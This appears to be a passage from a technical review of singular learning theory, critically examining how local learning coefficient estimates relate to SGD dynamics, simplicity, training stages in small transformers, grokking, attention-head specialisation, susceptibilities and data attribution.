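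The post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests the comparison directly on models with one or two weights, of the form y = P(w)x plus noise, where P is a polynomial. With one weight and a sufficiently high learning rate, SGD escaped from an ordinary quadratic minimum to a degenerate one, as expected from the Bayesian posterior. Raising the learning rate or making the quadratic minimum sharper increased the escape rate, while batch size had much less effect. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one during the experiment, although the posterior eventually concentrates on the more degenerate one.

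In two dimensions, SGD zigzagged along a line of minima towards its most degenerate point, slowing as it approached, if the loss was quadratic across the line. When the loss was flatter than quadratic in every direction, the runs stayed spread out along the line. The posterior moved towards the most degenerate point in both cases.

The noise in SGD explains the difference. Suppose the correct output is just noise e, so that the loss on one example is ½(P(w)x − e)². Its gradient is (P(w)x − e)x∇P(w). At a minimum, P(w) = 0, so the gradient is −ex∇P(w), and SGD moves only if ∇P(w) is nonzero. The Hessian at the minimum is proportional to ∇P(w)∇P(w)ᵀ, so the gradient noise is zero in exactly the directions where the curvature is zero.

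Two polynomials illustrate this. With P = w₁w₂², the population loss is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. On the vertical axis away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 and ∇P is nonzero. Noise pushes w₁ away from zero, and the resulting gradient moves the weights towards the horizontal axis, where the LLC is 1/4. With P = w₁²w₂³, the LLC is 1/4 on the vertical axis and 1/6 on the horizontal axis, but ∇P is zero on both axes, so a run that starts on the vertical axis never moves, whatever the batches.

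Added noise removes this obstacle. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), Langevin dynamics along a set of minima pulls the weights from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and the pull grows without limit as the weights approach the latter. The sampler that estimates the LLC therefore behaves more like Bayesian learning than the optimiser that trained the network does, so if the sampler reaches a degenerate region, that is not evidence that SGD would have found it.

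The toy models are far simpler than neural networks, which usually have some curved directions at any minimum, so SGD may get stuck less often in practice. There is better evidence that SGD favours flat minima, meaning those with low curvature, but low curvature does not imply a low LLC. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η, which is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 at 0.2.

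### Whether a low coefficient means simplicity

Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple functions, and researchers have offered this as an explanation of why they generalise. Singular learning theory appears to explain the bias. *Patterning* (2026) gives the usual account, that Bayesian inference favours simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by the LLC. In a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse objected that this reasoning is circular. Bayesian learning favours weights with a low LLC because they occupy more volume. If "simple" just means having a low LLC, then saying that networks favour simple solutions only restates that Bayesian learning favours weights with a low LLC.

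Lau and colleagues accept this point. They distinguish complexity for a particular model from complexity that does not depend on the model, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function. The LLC measures how precisely one must set the weights of a given model to obtain a function, and a different architecture can give the same function a different LLC.

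They show how far the two measures can diverge with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is the identity function, which a very short program can compute, and f₂ is a random lookup table, which needs a long one. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0.

If the correct function is the table, the model's error is w⁸(f₁ − f₂), so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. If the correct function is the identity, the error is (1 − w⁸)(f₂ − f₁). Near w = 1, 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so the squared error is proportional to (1 − w)² and the LLC is 1/2.

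The function with the short program therefore has the higher coefficient. If the loss is scaled to equal w¹⁶ for the table and (1 − w⁸)² for the identity, and the tolerance is 10⁻⁸, the weights that reproduce the table fill the interval from 0 to about 0.32. Those that reproduce the identity fill an interval of length 0.0000125, about 25,000 times shorter. By the formula λ/n, the excess test loss is also lower for the table, at 1/(16n) compared with 1/(2n) for the identity. In this model, Bayesian learning therefore needs less data to learn a random table than the identity, which is the simplest possible rule.

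Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived because its weight only mixes two functions chosen in advance, whereas the weights of a real network define the algorithm it carries out. They compare a real network's weights more to source code than to tuning constants. They suggest that the LLC might therefore correspond to a model-independent notion of complexity, for neural networks or some broader class of models. If so, a preference for a low LLC would be a real explanation of simplicity bias. They leave this to future research.

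Watanabe's network with two tanh units modestly supports the conjecture, because its coefficient is lower when the target is zero than when the target needs both units. The Pythia results are inconclusive, because the precision needed to store a network's weights also depends on the architecture. Testing the conjecture would require many functions whose complexity researchers can measure independently of any network, along with LLC estimates for networks that have learned them. The conjecture would gain support if the LLC estimates and the independent measure ranked the functions similarly across several architectures.

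## Following the coefficient through training

Researchers can also use LLC estimates to compare one network at different points in its training. They save the weights at many steps, estimate the LLC at each checkpoint with the same sampler settings, and plot the results next to the loss, usually with training steps on a logarithmic axis. They look for jumps, declines and brief plateaus in the estimate, which might mark changes in how the network works that the loss alone does not show.

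The architecture, data and training method stay the same along such a curve, so its checkpoints are somewhat easier to compare than separate networks. But the size of the weights and the curvature still change during training, and most checkpoints are not minima. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, reset the random seed before every estimate, so that each checkpoint receives the same noise and the same batches. This makes the curve smoother but doesn't remove any error that the checkpoints share. The method is also slow, and took them around 200 hours on an A100 GPU for one language model with about three million weights.

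### How more data can favour a more complex solution

The idea behind these curves comes from the free energy, which is about nL + λ log n for a region whose best weights have loss L and coefficient λ. As n grows, a small difference in loss eventually outweighs a large difference in λ, so the posterior moves to the region with the lower loss.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. Their free energies are:

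| Examples n | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,361 |
| 31,000 | 15,707 | 15,707 |
| 100,000 | 50,230 | 49,576 |

The two regions have equal free energy when n/log n equals 30/0.01 = 3,000, at about 31,000 examples. The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so the posterior switches abruptly. Going from odds of 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B takes only about 1,000 more examples.

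These switches always go towards lower loss and higher λ. If B had both lower loss and lower λ, the posterior would favour it at every sample size, apart from the effect of smaller terms in the free energy.

Ordinary training differs from this Bayesian process because the dataset stays fixed and only the number of steps increases. Hoogland and colleagues therefore call the Bayesian process an analogy that motivates their method. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* likewise separates the statistical question of which solution the posterior concentrates on from the dynamical question of when SGD moves to it.

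### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested both processes on the 18-weight network mentioned earlier, which is small enough to analyse by hand. It comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases. Only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1, and the network has to reproduce it.

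Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points where the arrows form regular polygons. All six inputs have an arrow in the hexagon, but one has none in the pentagon, and for that input the network outputs either zero or a constant 1/12, the input's average value.

For some of these shapes, counting free directions gives the exact LLC. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so the loss curves in only 17 of the 18 directions in weight space, and the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, because the two entries of its unused column and the matching bias can vary within limits, so its LLC is 14/2 = 7. Fixing that bias at 1/12 also fixes the unused column and raises the LLC to 8.5.

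The first four rows below form a path that SGD took in the experiments:

| Critical point | Loss | True LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one arrow inactive, two constant outputs | 0.153 | Not known | 4.1 |
| Square, one constant output | 0.104 | Not known | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one constant output | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The estimates are only roughly right. The last two are above 9, the highest possible LLC, which is half the number of weights. They also differ from each other, although the true values are equal. The hand-picked step sizes could also account for some of the rise from row to row.

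To test the Bayesian prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the whole posterior at different sample sizes with the No-U-Turn Sampler and classified the samples by shape. Their formula predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 601 examples, and in the samples it did so between 600 and 700. Without the formula's constant for the prior density at each shape, the predicted crossing would be near 445, so the terms beyond λ log n matter a great deal at such small n.

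There is also an unexplained factor of two between the likelihood printed in the paper, which contains half the squared error, and the losses used for the prediction, which contain the full squared error. Halving the losses would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300, so the agreement is convincing only if the sampling code also used the full squared error.

Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples and started SGD close to a square so that it would pass through several critical points. In about a quarter of 30 runs, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly to another. The LLC estimate jumped at each drop, producing what they call opposing staircases. In another 400 runs, started from posterior samples, the plateaus again matched the known critical points, and plateaus with lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

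They never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although with 1,000 examples the hexagon has the higher posterior probability. A Bayesian transition therefore need not happen in training. They propose the converse, that every transition in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their free-energy calculations supported it for most of the observed transitions but were inconclusive for two between high-loss squares, where the crossing would come at such small n that slight errors in the estimates could change the result.

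In this model, a step in the estimate almost certainly accompanies a change of structure, because anyone can plot the arrows and see the shape change. The estimate isn't needed to find the change, since it is visible in the plot and the loss drops at the same moment. The experiment checks the method under favourable conditions.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to networks whose structure is much harder to see. One was a transformer with two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They trained it to predict the next token in text from the Pile. Other researchers had already studied this type of network closely, so the team had a good idea of what to look for.

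They used a fixed procedure to divide training into stages. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero. They also placed a boundary where the curve flattened without becoming level, if the slope reached a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

They acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is measured in steps or log steps. These choices affect some boundaries more than others. A clear peak or trough has zero slope on either time scale, but a pause in the middle of a long rise or fall counts as a boundary only if the tolerance is loose enough.

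The procedure found five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token, and the estimate fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and the model began to use context much better |
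| LM5 | From 17,000 | They found no significant change |

When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. It relies on a first-layer head that marks each token with the one before it. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with the name "Dursley", which their tokenizer splits into three pieces. During LM3 and LM4, the model got better at completing the name when it reappeared in a passage.

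The evidence for these changes does not depend on the LLC. They measured attention on 10,000 random token sequences, where it is easy to recognise a head that attends to the previous token, or to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. To test whether the model used positions, they replaced its position information with zeros. This made almost no difference to the loss before the boundary between LM1 and LM2 but increased it afterwards, so the change in the use of positions closely matches that boundary.

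Other changes began before the boundary. The heads that later formed the induction circuit started to read each other's outputs in LM2, before their attention patterns changed. A boundary therefore marks when a change became large enough to affect the whole network's estimate, and the change may have begun earlier. Estimates for single attention heads can show more detail.

Five training runs with different random seeds all went through stages LM1 to LM4. In three of them, LM5 split into further stages. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the noisy estimates late in training.

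A one-layer version of the model fits the account less well. Like the two-layer model, it learned token pairs, began using positions and improved on common sequences at step 900. But step 900 was its second boundary instead of its first, because the estimate had already peaked around step 400 and then fallen. The study did not investigate the fall. The estimate can therefore rise in one network and fall in another during the same change in behaviour.

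The sampler settings also limit what these curves can show. The pull is as strong as in Lau and colleagues' test on a small language model, where it may hide all but the steepest directions. The fall in LM3 could therefore reflect lower total curvature (the Hessian trace) rather than greater degeneracy. A plot of the trace over the same checkpoints would help settle this, but the paper compares the two measures only for its other experiment.

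### Stages in learning linear regression

That experiment used transformers with about 50,000 weights. Each training sequence contains eight pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector with four entries and y = t·x plus noise. The vector t is the same throughout a sequence, but a new one is drawn at random for the next. To predict y, the model has to work out t from the earlier pairs, an ability called in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues again found five stages:

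| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learned to predict close to zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, many normalisation weights shrank, and the estimate fell |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spread to earlier layers, and the estimate kept falling |
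| LR5 | From 320,000 | They found no significant change |

A model that ignores the context does best by predicting zero, because t averages zero. In related models trained on a limited set of tasks, early predictions were closer to those for the average task than to zero. This supports the interpretation that the model learns the average task during LR1.

Some abilities were temporary. Early in LR2, the model improved on the first few pairs of a sequence while getting worse on later ones. By step 23,000, it handled moderately enlarged inputs well, but between about steps 75,000 and 130,000 it lost much of this ability while still improving on typical sequences. Training almost never includes such inputs, so losing the ability to handle them barely affects the training loss.

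All five stages appeared with each of five random seeds and varied very little between seeds. The first two boundaries were also visible in the loss curve, so the estimate is most useful in LR3 and LR4. The boundary between those two stages is less certain because the estimate decreases both before and after it, with no peak or trough there.

Hoogland and colleagues also computed the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but these two measures showed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature decreased while the LLC estimate was still rising, and from about step 120,000, it increased while the estimate was falling. In this experiment, at least, the estimate does not simply follow total curvature.

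### Why the estimate can fall

The decreases in λ during LM3, LR3 and LR4 do not fit the Bayesian transitions described earlier, in which λ increases. Because a lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy, an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start, and its posterior would not have concentrated on the more complex one. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from gradient-based training, and consider a full theoretical account an open problem.

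For the regression model, they propose that the shrinking normalisation weights are part of the cause. Each of these weights multiplies one signal before it enters the next layer. If the weight and its bias are both zero, the next layer's weights for that signal can take any value without changing the output.

Whether this lowers the true LLC depends on how many weights stop affecting the loss when one parameter is zero. Suppose s multiplies k weights, and all k products affect the loss. While s is nonzero, the loss fixes the k products, which contribute k/2 to the LLC. If the best value of every product is zero, the loss is s² times a sum of squares of the weights. At s = 0, as long as the weights are not all zero, the loss fixes only s, and the contribution is 1/2. The LLC therefore falls by (k − 1)/2, which is zero when k = 1.

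The shrinkage was strongest in the last normalisation module, where the prediction of y uses just one outgoing weight per signal. The multipliers and outgoing weights there contribute the same amount to the true LLC before and after the shrinkage, so any fall in it has to come from weights in earlier layers that now write to ignored signals, or from the normalisation modules that feed wider layers.

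The estimate can fall even if the true LLC does not. The printed settings for the regression models imply γ and nβ of about 67 each, so the cut-off on curvature is about 1. If a multiplier shrinks to a tenth of its value, the curvature in the weights it multiplies falls by a factor of 100. When a direction's curvature drops from 10 to 0.1, its contribution to the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.05, but its contribution to the true LLC stays at 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument requires the weights to become exactly zero, and that they may have missed other causes.

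### Whether the boundaries mark real changes

Hoogland and colleagues calculated the stage boundaries from the estimates rather than from the model's behaviour, which is better than drawing them by eye around known events. But they then searched many measures of behaviour, attention and weights for changes that coincided with the stages, and such a search is likely to find some matches by chance. Two stages, LM5 and LR5, match no known change. This is only weak evidence against the method, since the measures might have missed something. But the same explanation would cover any unmatched stage, so almost no result could have refuted the method.

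Several changes also happened within stages. In the regression model, in-context learning on later pairs levelled off at about step 23,000, more than halfway through LR2, and the changes on very large inputs suggest further substages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to appear as separate stages and describe the match as rough. A stricter test would fix the measures and boundary settings in advance, then compare the match with one from randomly placed boundaries.

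The paper does not claim that other transformers go through the same stages, and it describes establishing a causal link as beyond its scope. The preprint's title says that degeneracy "drives" development, but the title of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, does not make that claim.

The evidence supports using jumps and plateaus in the curve to choose which checkpoints to examine. In both experiments, some boundaries coincided with changes that independent measurements confirmed, and finding them did not require knowing the mechanism first. In a new network, however, a jump or plateau would not show what had changed, or prove that anything other than the scale of the weights had changed.

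### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize. The training loss is already close to zero by then, so it gives little sign of the change. If the generalizing solution has a lower LLC than the memorizing one, an estimate made on the training data might reveal the transition without test data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* (March 2026) reports such a pattern and credits Panickssery and Vaintrob with similar results in a 2023 hackathon project.

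The 2026 experiment trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that squared their inputs to add two numbers modulo 53. Over 100 random seeds, training accuracy saturated almost immediately while validation accuracy stayed low. The average LLC estimate rose to a peak, then declined as validation accuracy rose sharply. Although the sampler used only training data, the estimate followed much the same course as the validation loss.

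The paper interprets this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one. The curves are consistent with that, but the Hessian trace followed almost the same course, peaking before the networks generalised and then falling. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had saturated, when the estimate kept falling and the trace began to rise. During the transition, the trace would have been just as informative, and it needs much less computation.

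The theoretical part of the paper does not establish that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. It derives λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for a generic solution with K hidden units and numbers modulo p, which gives 80,896 for p = 53 and K = 1,024. The network has 162,816 weights, so a regular minimum would have a coefficient of 81,408. The formula therefore describes a solution with hardly any degeneracy beyond one rescaling symmetry for each hidden unit.

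For the memorizing solution, the paper gives a range from p(2p − 1)/2 to pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,100. The formula for memorization holds the first layer fixed and counts only output weights, so the formulas for the two solutions are not directly comparable. Comparing them anyway would rank the solutions in the wrong order for the paper's account of grokking.

The paper describes its value for the generalising solution as a reference value, and notes that the trained network could have a lower LLC if it effectively used fewer hidden units. By the same formula, the network could use at most about 343 of its 1,024 units to get below 27,100. The final estimates increased linearly with both p and K, as predicted, but this is weak support for the exact formula. The network has 3pK weights, so any estimate proportional to the number of weights would show the same trends.

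In December 2025, Lakkapragada asked whether the free energy could also predict how long grokking takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its activation energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 percent of the number pairs for training. For the 168 networks that grokked, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking and compared the difference in free energy with the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

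The logarithm of the delay tended to decrease as the difference in free energy increased, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with his hypothesis, although the formula as printed gives a positive slope if its temperature constant is positive. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok could also distort the result, since some might have grokked after a longer delay.

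The chemical analogy also requires the height of the barrier between two states, because the speed of a reaction depends on it. Two transitions with the same difference in free energy can have very different barriers. LLC estimates at the two end points cannot be used to find the barrier height, because they describe only the neighbourhoods of those points. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

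He repeated the test with 60 networks from the toy model of superposition and judged it inconclusive. The sign of the slope depended on how he chose the boundaries. It was positive when he smoothed the loss curve before looking for transitions, and negative when he used a simpler method to detect them.

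## Estimates for single components and kinds of data

A jump in the LLC estimate of a whole network doesn't show which weights are responsible or which patterns in the data they help to predict. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced two ways to narrow the estimate down. The first lets only the weights of a chosen component, such as one attention head, vary. The second measures the loss on a chosen kind of data. Researchers can use either or both.

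### The two refinements

Divide the network's weights into those of the component, v, and all the others, u, so that the trained network is w* = (u*, v*). The weight-refined LLC keeps u at u* and samples only v:

p(v) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(u*, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v*‖²),

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(u*, v)] − L_n(w*)).

In practice, the sampler computes an ordinary SGLD step and discards the part that would change u. The data-refined LLC replaces L_n in both formulas with L′_n, the loss on the chosen data. The sampler therefore uses the gradient of L′_n to take its steps and records the values of L′_n along the way.

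Most of the theory still applies to the first refinement. Freezing u leaves a smaller statistical model with v as its only parameter. If w* is a minimum of the population loss, v* is a minimum of the restricted loss. The smaller model also has relatively finite variance, because the inequality that defines this condition already holds for every weight vector near w*. Watanabe's theorem then applies, provided that no equally good v nearby has a lower exponent. Whether a Gaussian pull gives the right limit is still an open question, as it is for the whole network.

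The estimates for separate components don't add up to the estimate for the network, even in theory. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², the exponent at the origin is 1/2 for each weight alone and also 1/2 for both together, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. For w₁²w₂², the exponent is 0 for each weight alone, because fixing the other at zero makes the loss constant, but it is 1/2 for both together. A refined LLC therefore describes a component with the rest of the network held fixed, not that component's share of a total.

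The second refinement loses the main guarantee, because training did not minimise the loss on the new data. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w, training ended at w* = 0, and the new data have mean μ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the settings that Wang and colleagues used, exact sampling gives an estimate of about 0.065 − 3.66μ². This estimate is negative when μ exceeds about 0.13, although the true LLC at the new minimum is 1/2. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Structural Inference* that w* is more likely to remain a minimum if the new distribution is close to the original.

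Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the absolute values, but they expect the order of two heads' estimates to be correct. This weaker claim could also be wrong, since SGLD ranked two of the small polynomial networks incorrectly even with identical settings.

### One curve for each attention head

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined local learning coefficient of every attention head in a two-layer language model at checkpoints throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues had described the training stages of this model. Each layer has eight heads, with about 33,000 weights per head.

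They also classified the heads by what each one does at the end of training, without using the estimates. They replaced each head's output with its average over the data (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss increased most. They automatically matched these tokens to templates for repeated sequences, closing brackets and common phrases, then inspected the results by hand. The first number in a head's name is its layer and the second is its index within that layer, both counted from zero.

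| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | The other eleven | Predict common sequences, often with gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

The curves of the heads in a layer start out similar and then diverge. Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the training data to its curve on computer code, then grouped the joined curves with K-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby curves together. In layer 1, using two clusters separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, and three other clustering methods gave the same result. Picking two of the eight heads at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of selecting both induction heads.

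The match is looser in layer 0. With two clusters, multigram head 0:0 joined the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, some methods isolated 0:0 and others isolated the current-token head. Early in training, head 0:0 attended mainly to spaces, so its curve may reflect its history rather than its final role. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard quality scores worked poorly with only eight curves per layer.

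When applied to three networks trained with other random seeds, the clusters from this run mostly sorted the heads correctly, although the position and number of induction heads varied. In one network, a previous-token head fell into the current-token cluster, and in another, the current-token head did not stand out.

In layer 1, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences had higher final LLC estimates. Induction and bracket-matching heads, which follow rules with short descriptions, had lower ones. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the information needed to specify a component's weights. But the counts of memorised sequences are approximate, because the researchers compiled some of the templates by looking at the affected tokens.

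The sampler settings also affect what these heights mean. The pull suppresses directions with curvature below about 6.7, and at a step size of 0.001 the chain would diverge in any purely quadratic direction with curvature above about 127. For the whole network, Wang and colleagues found Hessian eigenvalues as high as 5,000 at some point in training. The estimates therefore mainly describe directions of moderate curvature.

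At the end of training, the Hessian trace and the refined LLC ranked the heads in a similar order. So did the increase in loss when a head's output was replaced with its output on a different text. Anyone who only wants to rank the heads of a finished network could use either of these measures instead of the LLC, with less tuning. The differences between the measures were clearer during training, when the Hessian trace was noisier than the refined LLC and did not group the layer 1 heads as well.

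### What heads specialise in

Changing the data used for the estimates can distinguish heads that look alike on the training distribution. Code contains many repeated names and constructions, so Wang and colleagues predicted higher estimates on code than on the training data for the induction heads, and lower estimates for heads that had memorised phrases uncommon in code. The estimates agreed with both predictions.

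At the end of training, induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same estimate on the original data, but on code the estimate for 1:6 was much higher. Mean ablation supported this distinction, since removing 1:6 most harmed predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, while the tokens that depended on 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose.

The two heads also developed at different times. On code, the estimate for 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before the estimate for 1:6. To check this, the researchers ablated one induction head and measured how much the network still improved with more context. The improvement due to each head appeared around when that head's estimate peaked.

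These checks confirm the behaviour, but they don't show that the geometry around the two heads differs in the way the theory describes, because part of an estimate on code comes from the sampler moving downhill to lower loss, and the slope can differ between heads. For the whole network, estimates on scientific abstracts and on other human languages mostly resembled the original curve shifted up or down, but estimates on code did not.

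### The multigram circuit

A single attention head can predict a simple multigram, but a longer or nested one may need heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that such cooperation would displace simple multigrams that the heads had learned earlier. To look for this, they trained a one-layer transformer M, which can learn only the simpler patterns, and used its predictions in place of real text. The loss became

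L′(w) = average over contexts x of KL(M(x) ‖ p(· | x, w)),

where the KL divergence compares the two models' predictions for the next token.

Early in training, the estimates with this loss resembled the ordinary weight-refined ones. From about step 6,500, they fell relative to the ordinary estimates in all heads. The large falls in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads were easy to explain, because these heads helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had other roles by the end of training. A similarly large fall in the multigram heads of layer 0 was surprising, because they still seemed to be predicting multigrams. The researchers proposed that these heads had begun to pass information to multigram heads in layer 1.

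The fall has a less interesting possible cause. As the two-layer network improves on M, it moves away from the minimum of this loss. The sampler can then lower the loss by making the network more like M, which reduces the estimate whatever the heads contain. The evidence for a circuit therefore rests mainly on three checks that don't involve sampling:

- **Ablation.** At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, ablating it mostly affected closing brackets, much like ablating head 1:5.
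- **Path patching.** The researchers ablated the layer 0 multigram heads only in the input to head 1:5. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, the loss increased from about the predicted time onwards. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.
- **Composition scores.** These scores, computed from the weights, measure how strongly one head reads another's output. Between the multigram heads of the two layers, the scores fell early in training and then rose together from about step 8,500.

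Together they are good evidence that head 1:5 depends on layer 0 for nested brackets. The evidence for one circuit that includes all eleven multigram heads is weaker, because the path patching tested only 1:5. The refined estimates were useful for suggesting which heads and which period to examine.

### Susceptibilities

A data-refined estimate needs a new sampling run for every dataset. Baker and colleagues avoid this by calculating how a component would respond to a very small change in the data. If a share η of the data comes from a new source, the loss becomes L + ηΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. For any quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights, the susceptibility is

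χ = (1/nβ) × dE[φ]/dη at η = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance appears because the new data multiply the density of the samples by exp(−nβηΔL), so weights with a high ΔL become less likely. Estimating it requires only samples from the original distribution, so the same samples can be used for any number of data sources.

Baker and colleagues study one head by letting φ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights move. The average of nβφ is then the head's weight-refined LLC, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This description is not exact, because φ uses the old loss even after the data change. Suppose the loss is hw²/2 on the old data and h′w²/2 on the new. Without a pull, the susceptibility is −(h′ − h)/(2h(nβ)²). This is negative if the loss has higher curvature on the new data, although the LLC is 1/2 for every mixture of the two,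 so a susceptibility can reflect a change in curvature with no change in degeneracy.

The new source can be a single token y after a context x, which gives −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L), where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Once the average over tokens is subtracted, the sign has a rough interpretation. A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the network overall tend to harm this prediction too, so the head seems to support it. A positive value suggests that the head works against the prediction.

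Baker and colleagues applied this to a 3-million-weight transformer of the same design, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset. They put the results in a table with one row per token and one column per head, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first component accounted for 95 percent of the variance in layer 0 and 99 percent in layer 1, and was almost the same for every head. It separated the ends of words from their beginnings, which they interpreted as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

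The estimator may produce some of this shared pattern by itself. It combines samples in which only one head moves with samples in which the whole network moves. The second set contributes the term

E_head[φ] × E_network[ℓ_xy − L].

Only the first factor depends on the head, so this term varies across tokens in the same way for all heads. Part of the first component may therefore reflect how fragile each prediction is when the whole network changes.

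The second component is more informative about the heads, although it explains only 1.8 percent of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4 percent in layer 1. Its weights are positive on all five heads of the induction circuit (the previous-token, current-token and induction heads) and negative on the other eleven. The induction circuit also appeared in the second component of three more training runs. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can recover a known structure. The third component matched the bracket-matching heads less clearly.

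The method is expensive for larger networks because each head needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues report spending around $2,000 on all 384 heads of Pythia 410M at one checkpoint, and $5,000 for Pythia 1.4B. They don't expect principal component analysis alone to be enough for models of that size.

Gordon and colleagues used a different analysis for Pythia-14M. They computed one susceptibility per head for each of 780,000 tokens in context, removed the pattern shared by all heads, and connected tokens with similar results in a graph. They then searched for groups with few connections to the rest of the graph and found 510 clusters. Some contain words that start a sentence, and others contain the exponent 2 in formulas or the brackets in multiple-choice questions.

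Their theory writes the list of susceptibilities for a token as

χ_xy = Σ_k s_k(xy) χ_k − χ̄,

where k runs over patterns in the data, s_k measures how much pattern k explains why y follows x, χ_k is the model's response to that pattern, and χ̄ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. The values s_k depend only on the data, so a cluster shows that the model responds to a pattern but not how it computes the prediction.

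Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, which learn recurring patterns in a network's internal activity. Those autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so a missing match is hard to interpret. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This is evidence that they aren't an accident of one small network, though training on the same text should by itself give models many patterns in common.

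### Influence between examples

If φ is the loss on a single example, the same calculation measures how training on one example affects another. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates such effects from SGLD samples in which all the weights can move. Up to a scale factor, the influence of training example i on the loss for example j is

−Cov(ℓ_i(w), ℓ_j(w)).

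If the losses on examples i and j rise and fall together across samples, giving i more weight should lower the loss on j. Dividing the covariance of the two losses by the product of their standard deviations gives a correlation, which is easier to compare between pairs.

Classical influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist at a degenerate minimum. Near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic and the gradients of single examples are not zero, the covariance is approximately

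∇ℓ_iᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_j,

where I is the identity matrix. The pull makes the inverse exist and limits the contribution of flat directions. The samples also capture effects beyond the quadratic approximation, but the result depends on γ and nβ for the same reason as an LLC estimate does.

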